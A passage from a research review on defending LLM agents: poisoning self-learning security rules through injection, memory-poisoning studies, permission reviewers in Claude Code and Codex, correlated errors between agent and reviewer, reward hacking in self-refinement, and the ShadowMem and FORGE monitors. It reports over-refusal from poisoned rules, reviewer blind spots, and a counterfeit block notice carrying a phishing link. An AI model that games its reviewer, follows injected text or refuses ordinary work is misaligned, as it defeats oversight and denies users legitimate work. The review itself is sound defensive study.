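If the agent ignores the hidden instruction, the judge finds no harm and SED has nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried two injections, one in Slack and one in a simulated bank, eight times each on each of four models. Nemotron followed 15 of the 16, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b followed 13, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 followed none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test.

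This limits the attack to agents that a given injection can fool, but those agents also gain the most from SED. A better injection, such as the role spoofing that Edelman and colleagues tested with similarly ordinary tasks, might also fool the resistant models.

The attack also works only if the synthesizer mistakenly writes an over-broad rule. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, the synthesizer sometimes wrote a narrow rule instead, so the attack's effect varied more.

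A related attack works without an injection. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reflect on past tasks and store general lessons. The attacker, an ordinary user, submits unusual problems with correct solutions that would rarely work elsewhere, and warns of severe consequences for solving them any other way. The cases contain nothing false enough for a filter to reject, but the agent turns them into a general rule. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 91.4% to 40.3% with GPT-4o, and from 98.9% to 28.6% with the stronger GPT-5.4 in a different agent framework. These agents were not learning security rules, so the results are only limited direct evidence about SED. They suggest that a model can draw an over-broad lesson from sound evidence in many settings, particularly when the evidence comes with a frightening warning.

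### Five attempts to corrupt the rules directly

Noor and Jiang also tried to make SED less secure, by attacking different parts of the system. All five attempts failed:

- They tried to get an attacker's instruction copied into a stored rule. The synthesizer described the attack in general terms and left the instruction out.
- They added many other memories to push a useful rule out of the agent's context. The retriever still ranked the useful rule highly, because it selects by relevance.
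- They introduced related rules so that the organizer would combine them into an unsafe one. The organizer kept or strengthened the protection.
- They placed false reports of successful harm in tool output, such as fake audit logs. The judge was not fooled in any of ten cases, apparently because it looked at what the agent had done.
- They divided a harmful result into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

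These results are encouraging, since the path from a tool result to the system prompt looks like an obvious way to inject instructions. But the tests were small, and even with ten failures out of ten, the true success rate could still be about a quarter. The judge and synthesizer also ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is more resistant to injection than the agent's model. In the original design, the same model that falls for an injection would also judge the result and write the rule.

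### Rules learned from false alarms

SED can learn over-broad rules even without an attacker. When Noor and Jiang gave it legitimate but sensitive tasks, its judge sometimes labelled them harmful. The tasks included adding an internal colleague, summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it, and correcting a field in a record. Each mistake can produce a rule against ordinary work. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

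Le and colleagues had also seen the judge mark some harmless AgentHarm tasks as harmful because they involve steps that look bad in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The resulting rules blocked similar tasks.

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a comparable system that learns a rule only if it has also classified the user's input as something other than harmless. This extra condition would prevent some false alarms. But in a hidden injection attack, the user's own request is normally harmless, so the condition might stop the system from learning about those attacks.

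### Two repairs

Noor and Jiang tested two ways to keep the rules narrow. The first gives the synthesizer the attack together with a matched harmless example that the rule has to allow, such as a user directly asking for a colleague to join a channel.

The other repair is a gate on storage, which tests each proposed rule in four steps:

1. A language model writes eight legitimate requests of the same type as the attack, including single and bulk additions and invitations to insiders and outsiders. It sees only the rule and the attack.
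2. A fixed check looks for rules that forbid adding, inviting or granting access without regard to who asked. A language model also judges whether the rule would reject the eight requests.
3. If the rule is too broad by either test, the synthesizer rewrites it to exempt requests that come directly from the user. It gets at most two tries.
4. The gate accepts the new version if it still detects the original attack and is no longer too broad. If no version passes, the gate keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack and logs the case.

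The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks that each agent completed. For gpt-oss, it covers only the two tasks the agent could do reliably without the poisoned rule.

| Version of SED | Nemotron | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| With a matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |

Both repairs helped both agents, and the original injection still failed in all 60 attempts each time. The gate did better on Nemotron and the matched example did better on gpt-oss, so neither is clearly better overall. The gate's main advantage on Nemotron was in bulk additions, which the agent completed in eight of ten repetitions with the gate and three of ten with the matched example. The matched example shows the synthesizer one permitted case, whereas the eight generated requests cover several.

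The gate left 15 of the 25 proposed rules unchanged because they already took account of who was asking. It narrowed nine and failed on one. That one failure can't explain all of the remaining refusals. In some cases, the agent refused a request that the rule correctly exempted, because the request closely resembled the attack. The same weakness had appeared with Claude Code's malware reminder.

The gate also had an easier task than it would in general use. Its fixed check tests for membership and access rules, the kind of rule the experiment was designed to produce. The charity would need a different check for rules about publishing.

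### Membrane and the value of paired examples

The idea of the matched example comes from *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Membrane is a separate guard that reads each request and either admits or refuses it. Its memory consists of *cells*, each describing a type of attack, the conditions for blocking it, and similar requests the guard should let through. The guard reads the relevant cells but the working agent does not, so a bad cell cannot influence how the agent works, though it can still block a legitimate request.

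Choi and colleagues poisoned this memory to teach the guard either that harmless requests were harmful or that harmful requests were harmless. They introduced some of the poison through the normal learning process and wrote the rest directly into the memory. The table shows false refusals when the guard was taught that harmless requests were harmful, and attack success when it was taught the reverse.

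| Poison and route | Clean memory | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals, through learning | 10.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| False refusals, written directly | 10.8% | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Attack success, through learning | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Attack success, written directly | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

False refusals rose by up to 21.3 percentage points, while attack success barely changed. Even poison meant to let attacks through raised false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2% when it went through the learning process. Choi and colleagues attribute the low attack success to the guard treating cells as background information and making its own decision. Once a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, it is probably also easier to make it refuse than comply.

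Together with the results from Noor and Jiang, this suggests that over-refusal is the more likely failure when someone poisons a defence's memory. The evidence covers only two systems, and Membrane's poisoning tests used chat requests, not agents with tools.

Choi and colleagues countered direct writes by giving unvetted cells a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval. Those cells no longer reached the guard, and false refusals returned to 10.8% at the higher level of poisoning. This would not have helped against Noor and Jiang's attack, because SED's own synthesizer wrote the rule after a genuine attack, so the rule came from a trusted source.

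Membrane also depends heavily on its harmless examples. Choi and colleagues added the system's components one at a time and measured false refusals on AgentHarm. Adding written exceptions to the cells did not reduce the false refusal rate, which went from 27.3% to 29.3%. Adding a real harmless counterpart for each attack then reduced it to 13.2%. A language model apparently cannot write useful exceptions without seeing a case that needs one. The counterparts in these tests were ready-made, but a deployed system would have to find or generate them.

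### Frozen and evolving rule stores

An operator can let the store keep learning, or freeze it once it has enough rules. Both research groups compared the two options. In the table, the SED attack test used rules frozen after 100 harmful requests. The Membrane test used persuasive arguments as the attack and began with a small memory containing no examples of that attack.

| Test | Frozen | Evolving |
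|---|---|---|
| SED, X-Teaming attack success | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| SED, score on harmless AgentHarm tasks | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Membrane, success of persuasion attacks on AgentHarm | 73.9% | 34.5% |
| Membrane, false refusals in the same test | 5.1% | 17.0% |

Without any defence, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4% of the time in this test, so the frozen rules removed 43% of successful attacks and the evolving rules removed 60%. Membrane ran 12 such comparisons. Continued learning lowered attack success in all of them and raised false refusals in 11.

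Choi and colleagues count this as a clear improvement because their overall score gives equal weight to stopping attacks and admitting harmless requests. In most real systems, harmless requests are much more common than attacks. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are persuasion attacks. At the rates in the table, continued learning would stop about 39 more attacks and refuse about 1,180 more harmless requests. The harmless requests in this test were counterparts of the attacks, so ordinary ones would probably be refused less often. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile also depends on what an attack can do. Refusing about 30 harmless requests for each attack stopped may be justified if the attack is a large theft, but not if it is a rude email.

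Freezing the rules also prevents anyone from adding a bad one later. But any bad rule already in the store stays there, and the defence no longer adapts to new attacks. A compromise is to let the system propose rules continuously and add them in batches after a test.

### What to test before storing a rule

A defence could add a rule only after checking that the harm really happened. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) permits a new lesson only after official feedback has verified a failure, and it bars lessons that contain attack text, private data or a script for a single case. Requiring verification would prevent most rules based on false alarms, but it would not have stopped Noor and Jiang's attack, because that attack did real harm.

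The scope of the rule therefore needs its own test, and the simplest is to replay earlier tasks with the new rule in place. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent can propose rules for itself, but the surrounding software decides which ones to keep. It rejects any rule that makes a previously successful case worse, however much the rule helps with its target. If it has no suitable earlier cases, it runs a weaker trial on new tasks instead. The lack of earlier cases matters for security because an overly broad rule can cause harm on legitimate but rare requests.

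*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests. The first rejects changes that add unsupported restrictions or remove abilities unnecessarily. The second scores the agent on safety and usefulness with the change in place. On the benchmark the system learned from, attack success fell from 8.6% to 5.5% and the usefulness score rose from 33.5% to 47.6%. Learned rules can thus improve both safety and usefulness, at least when a benchmark supplies reliable scores.

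*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in commercial use at the security company Sangfor, whose system retrains a small guard model instead of adding rules to a context. A new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. The score penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. For a new category of harm, the harmless training examples all concern the same topic as the harm. A guard learning to block help with gambling, for example, is also trained on requests for material that discourages gambling. Employees confirm each threat before training starts, partly to make the process hard to poison, and spend about two hours on each. Because the five-point limit is measured against the previous version, small losses could add up over many rounds, although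 they did not in the six rounds the paper reports.

Tests of this kind are not always worthwhile. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that learns rules for handling shipments. One redesign that skipped the test lost 9 to 11 points of accuracy. But in a controlled comparison, the test made no difference to the choice of action and lowered the accuracy of a second decision by about five points, which suggests that a test can reject good rules as well as bad ones. The developers switched it off because of these results.

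An attacker may also target requests that the test does not include. The same problem arose in the 2000s, when researchers built systems that automatically wrote filters against computer worms. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how an attacker could trick such a system into writing a filter that blocked normal traffic. They later argued that testing each new filter on a collection of normal traffic does not solve the problem if normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and devised two attacks that such a test could not stop. Noor and Jiang generate fresh requests for each rule, which makes their test harder to predict, but no one seems to have tried an attack designed to get past it.

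Two further checks follow from how SED works. The first is to run the agent with the rule in its context, because agents sometimes refused legitimate requests even when the rule exempted them. Noor and Jiang's gate cannot detect this because it only reads the rule. The second is to repeat the test when the model changes, because the result may differ between agents, as it did between Nemotron and gpt-oss.

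The gate examines the synthesizer's proposals, but the organizer can later combine several approved narrow rules under a more general parent, which the retriever adds to the system prompt. The parent could lose the exemptions that the gate had put in. It would be safer to send every rewritten parent through the same test as a new rule.

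## Permission reviewers that judge an agent from its own transcript

SED's judge reads the record of a task after the agent finishes. Claude Code and Codex can have a model read the record during the task and decide whether the agent's next action may run. Users used to make these decisions themselves, but they approved nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command that begins with "python".

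An automatic reviewer allows or refuses an agent's actions and sends the agent a message after each refusal. It bases its decisions on the session's transcript, much of which the agent wrote, so its independence from the agent depends partly on which parts it reads.

### What the reviewers read

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Most read-only actions and edits to project files go ahead without review, and the user's own rules settle some other cases. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to a classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5. In the original design, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step.

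The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It does not read the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. Leaving out tool results keeps instructions planted in files and web pages away from the classifier. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

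Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The housing charity could have a similar problem if a staff member had prepared the report and the agent's publishing command gave only the file's name. The phone numbers would then appear only in a tool result, which the classifier does not read.

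Codex's version, Auto-review, uses a separate Codex agent running on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It runs only when the working agent asks to do something outside its sandbox, such as writing to a folder elsewhere on the machine. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. This reviewer is more likely to notice the phone numbers, but it also reads more text from the agent and from outsiders.

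| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Agent's visible messages | Left out | Included |
| Tool results | Left out | Relevant ones included |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | Left out | Left out |
| Reply after a refusal | Usually the name of a rule | A rationale and instructions |
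| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic's description of the classifier's input covers requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the agent's own model requests, and the description may not apply to those sessions.

Subagents complicate the review because the main agent writes a subagent's instructions, but they appear in the subagent's transcript as the user's message. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's finished work. If it finds a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the start, so this check is only advisory.

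### After a refusal

Claude Code originally gave the agent a reason for each refusal, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex returns the reviewer's reason with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by other means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

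Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of the reviewer's refusals. In their illustration of 10,000 internal actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer approach after four of these refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Users can overrule a reviewer, within limits. In Claude Code, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. Users can't override some rules, including the built-in one against sending data out. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

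Claude Code and Codex both limit repeated refusals, because each new proposal gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If a reviewer missed 10% of bad proposals at random, an agent that made three would get at least one through about 27% of the time. When an agent reaches the limit, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and Codex ends the agent's turn.

Claude Code used to end the run at this point if nobody was at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action is still blocked, but the agent keeps working. An overnight job at the charity could therefore have dozens of actions blocked before anyone looked at it.

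### The makers' error rates

Anthropic published these results for the original classifier:

| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

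*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate. Much of the difference came from file edits, which the classifier does not review.

In internal use at OpenAI, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests it received. In synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to block. In a test with harder cases, Auto-review would have stopped at least one action in 96.1% of the recorded runs.

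These figures cannot be used to rank the two products, because the reviewers handle different actions and the makers used different tests. Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no reviewer or sandbox, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a reviewer, so this test shows little about how well their reviewer works. Auto-review and the sandbox together prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol would otherwise have carried out. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

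### When agent and reviewer fail together

The separate error rates of an agent and its reviewer are not enough to work out how much harm gets through. If an agent makes a harmful mistake on 10% of tasks, the reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes, and the two fail independently, then 10% × 10% = 1% of tasks end in harm.

Now add a single cause that defeats both of them on 2% of tasks, such as an ambiguous phrase that each model reads as permission. The old rates still hold for the other 98%, so the total is

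2% + 98% × 1% = 2.98%.

About 3% of tasks now end in harm, three times as many as before. Part of the increase comes from the agent making more mistakes overall, but even if its total error rate stayed at 10%, 2% + 8% × 10% = 2.8% of tasks would end in harm.

The shared cause also limits how much a better reviewer can reduce harm. If the reviewer missed only 1% of ordinary mistakes, harm would fall from 1% to 0.1% of tasks without the shared cause, but only from about 3% to 2.1% with it. A second reviewer with the same weakness would do no better.

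The makers' tests don't show how large this shared part is. For example, Anthropic's 52 real cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they don't include any mistakes that nobody noticed.

Even people miss some of the same dangerous commands that a classifier misses. In a later study, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier refused 937 (89%). The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Six is a small number, and the testers were not protecting their own projects, but the commands that got past the classifier appear to have been harder for people to spot too.

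A reviewer can lose its independence because it reads text that the agent or an attacker wrote, because it has learned the same mistakes as the agent, or because the agent has adapted to its comments.

### Text that both models read

Stripping the transcript reduces the agent's influence over the reviewer but cannot remove it, because the agent also writes the commands under review. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems and found in experiments that a model-based permission monitor receives text that the agent controls. In general, a harness that loses track of where text came from can mislead both the agent and its reviewer at once.

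Shared text can also cause errors without an attacker. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md content as the agent, so a line such as "never force push" influences both. If the charity's file contained an outdated note that all tenants had agreed to be named, both models would be working from the same mistake. Anthropic does prevent the classifier from loading its settings from the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise supply its own permissions.

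The two models can also lose the same instruction. When a user writes "don't push" in the conversation, the classifier blocks pushes as long as that message is in the transcript. If the harness compacts the context and drops the message, the classifier loses the restriction, and the agent probably does too. A deny rule in the settings avoids this because it does not depend on the transcript.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands the user had not approved. They also warn that Auto-review does not defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

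### Models that make the same mistakes

Both companies use their own models to review their own agents. Any measure of how similar such a reviewer is to an agent needs to account for accuracy, because two good models will often agree just by both being right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed such a measure for multiple-choice questions, called CAPA:

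κₚ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

The observed agreement, *c*ₒ, is the average chance that the two models pick the same option. For each question, that chance is the sum over the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂, the probabilities the two models give that option. The expected agreement, *c*ₑ, is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. A κₚ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum.

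For instance, two models might each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 20% × 20% × ¼ = 1%, so *c*ₑ is 0.65. If they actually agree on 79% of questions, κₚ is 0.14 / 0.35, or 0.4.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

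They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. These results are correlations, so they cannot establish that similarity caused the generous marks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same trend in a separate analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. This was more likely when the models shared a developer, and also when they were more accurate. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it tended to overrate models weaker than itself. A permission reviewer might likewise approve a harmful action that it would have taken itself.

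More recent models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and measured the correlation between the models' errors. They converted the average correlation ρ among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test.

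| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on nearly 5%. Using a reviewer from another company would not obviously help, because leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. Question difficulty, as measured by the small models' errors, did not explain the pattern.

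The errors of leading and small models were much less correlated, at only 0.07. Mixing them produced the most independent group, but the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right more often. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three. Independence therefore helps, but not if the additional reviewer is too weak. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the gate became less effective when they replaced Qwen, which had been overseeing itself, with models from other developers.

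A different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Possible causes include shared training, unstated grading conventions, and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference marks.

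All these experiments concern answers to questions or the quality of written work. A permission reviewer has a narrower task and often sees different text than the agent does, so its errors may be more independent of the agent's. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how strongly its agents' errors correlate with their reviewers' errors.

### A judge's comments as a target

An agent that reads a judge's comments can learn to satisfy the judge without improving its work. An early demonstration came from Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They gave one model two roles, the author and the judge of a college application essay:

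1. The judge scored the essay against a rubric and wrote suggestions.
2. The author rewrote the essay, using the scores and suggestions.
3. The new version went back to the judge, for five rounds in all.
4. Human readers, who never saw two versions of the same essay, scored the results against the same rubric.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The model's weights never changed, so the effect came entirely from text in the context. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones.

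The gap appeared when author and judge could see the same number of earlier rounds. It was no longer statistically significant when one could see more rounds than the other, even though this gave one of them more text to read. The experiment started from 23 essays, so it could have missed a smaller gap. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect, and human scores for its essays improved in the later rounds.

Two years later, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a related weakness in ten newer models, without any rounds of feedback. They asked models to rate an action they had just taken, such as writing a code patch, and to rate the same action in a new conversation where it was part of a user's message. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

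The bias was strongest for bad work, which made good and bad work harder to tell apart. In a new conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated each patch in the same reply that contained it, and to 92% when it did so in the next reply. In one test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed an injected instruction. More reasoning did not consistently help.

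Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself. The effect depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Reviewing the action in a separate model call with its own context, as Auto-review does, should therefore avoid much of this bias, even if the reviewer and the agent run on similar models. It does not remove mistakes that both models have learned.

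Permission reviewers comment less than an essay judge, but the agent still learns from a refusal what the reviewer objected to. It may then remove the harm or only make its next proposal look better. Trębacz and colleagues monitor Codex for attempts to game the reviewer, though they don't report how often these occur. Claude Code's short replies give an agent less to adapt to, but in the experiments on explained refusals, agents usually finished more of their work when they learned the reason.

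Khullar and colleagues also warn that tests on fixed examples can make a monitor look more reliable than it is in use. The makers' published miss rates seem to come mostly from collected or synthetic actions, so they may not reflect what happens when an agent reads a refusal and tries again. A test could cover this by letting the agent continue after each refusal and counting harmful outcomes at the end of the task.

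## Monitors that keep their records and decisions outside the agent's context

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex judge an agent from a transcript the agent helped write, and both reply to the agent after a refusal. An overseer can avoid much of this exchange by keeping its own notes or rules where the agent cannot write, and by acting mainly through allowing or blocking the agent's actions. At the housing charity, such an overseer would note privately that the draft contains tenants' phone numbers, stop the publishing command and alert a member of staff.

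### An overseer with its own memory

Some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. An agent may routinely search for a file, look up a contact and send an email, but together these steps can leak a confidential document. An overseer that checks only the latest step misses the pattern. If it rereads the whole transcript at every step, the total amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of steps, and early clues get lost among later text.

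Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, describe a system called ShadowMem that keeps short security notes instead. It borrows the idea of a shadow stack, a protected second copy of the addresses that a program returns to after each subroutine. ShadowMem works as follows at each step *t*:

1. The agent proposes an action, *a*ₜ, which does not run yet.
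2. A *memory manager*, which is a language model, reads its previous notes and the last completed step, *s*ₜ₋₁, and writes new notes: *m*ₜ = *M*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *s*ₜ₋₁). They cover what the user wants, any security concerns, and similarities to known attacks.
3. A judge reads the notes and the proposed action, but not the transcript. It returns a decision and a reason: (*d*ₜ, *e*ₜ) = *J*(*a*ₜ, *m*ₜ).
4. If the judge approves, the action runs. Otherwise the run stops, and the reason goes to a human operator.

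The manager and the judge are the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with different instructions. Wang and colleagues trained it on labelled runs, rewarding the judge for correct decisions and the manager for notes that led to them. The manager could also earn credit for later correct decisions, with the credit multiplied by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.25, a correct decision two steps later counted for one-sixteenth as much as an immediate one.

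In one set of tests the attacker was the user, who led an agent based on GPT-5.1 through a chain of innocent-looking requests.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | None |
| Trained judge that reads the transcript | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| ShadowMem before training | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| ShadowMem after training | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

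Before training, ShadowMem stopped every attack by blocking everything. The test was also small, with 18 harmless tasks and probably 24 attacks, since the attack rates are all multiples of 1/24. The difference between 16.7% and 8.3% would then be two attacks.

In the other tests, the attacker planted instructions in tool results over several steps. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ShadowMem lowered the attack success rate from 98.2% to zero, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 62.2% to 59.5%. An earlier defence, IPIGuard, also stopped all of these attacks, and with it the agent completed 56.8% of the harmless tasks. For these tests, Wang and colleagues set γ to zero, so the manager got no credit for notes that became useful later.

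The private notes can also contain mistakes that no attacker put there. In one published trace from the first set of tests, the hostile user asks the agent to email a confidential strategy document to a contact at another company. ShadowMem's first notes describe the contact as a potential partner. By the third step, they describe the contact as an executive at a competitor. Nothing in the trace supports this change, but the judge gives it as a reason for blocking the email. Blocking the email was right, but the operator would read an unfounded reason for it.

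### A counterfeit block notice

Another trace shows how an attacker can imitate an overseer. A user asks an agent to read a web page. The page contains planted text, written as if by the user, that directs the agent to a colleague's inbox and to a page with an invented security policy. A later tool result looks like an error message from a security system. According to it, the policy has blocked access to outside pages, and the agent can restore access by sending a colleague a link, which is a phishing link.

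ShadowMem labels the policy and the proposed remedy as fabricated in its notes, and the judge rejects all three actions that follow from the planted text. In normal use, the first rejection would have ended the run before the false notice appeared. Wang and colleagues printed the rest of the run to show the complete attack.

Like many real guardrail messages, the false notice gives a refusal followed by advice on how to continue. An agent that has learned to follow such advice has some reason to follow this too. A harness could protect the agent by checking each block notice against the overseer's own log. If the overseer has blocked nothing, the notice is false.

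The notes at the end of the trace contain a different mistake, attributing the planted claims to the user, who had asked only to read the page. The judge still approved the user's original request, but the overseer had lost track of where the text in its memory came from. In a longer session, this error could make the overseer suspicious of an honest user.

### Rules in place of a judge

A monitor can avoid such misreadings by applying fixed rules to a record of events. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes one called FORGE, whose rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. FORGE treats the agent and all outside content as possibly hostile and trusts only its own software and the rules.

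FORGE records every message, tool call and result in a graph, with a link from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. A rule against leaks can then be short:

deny(*a*) if external_send(*a*) and tainted(*a*) and has_secret(*a*)

An action is tainted if it depends, directly or through other events, on untrusted input. FORGE traces dependence on secrets the same way, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. But the rule would be too strict for the housing charity, because every complaints report depends on letters from outsiders and on private records. FORGE would block even a properly redacted report, so the charity would need another rule that allows a report after a redaction check.

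How much useful work the agent can still do depends largely on the choice of rules. The table compares two sets of rules on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. In all three rows, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Rules | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
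| No consequential action after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Checks on who requested the action and where its details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The more precise rules gave nearly the same protection and reduced the completion of harmless tasks by 21 percentage points, less than half the reduction under the less precise rules. In simulated customer service, where agents mostly broke procedural rules by mistake, FORGE raised the completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The monitor typically reached a decision in under a millisecond.

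Rules also have to anticipate different ways of writing the same action. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built four monitors of increasing strictness and tested them on 33 harmful variants of tool calls. A list of allowed tools let through 27, simple checks on the arguments let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and a monitor that permitted only what the user's task required let through 1.

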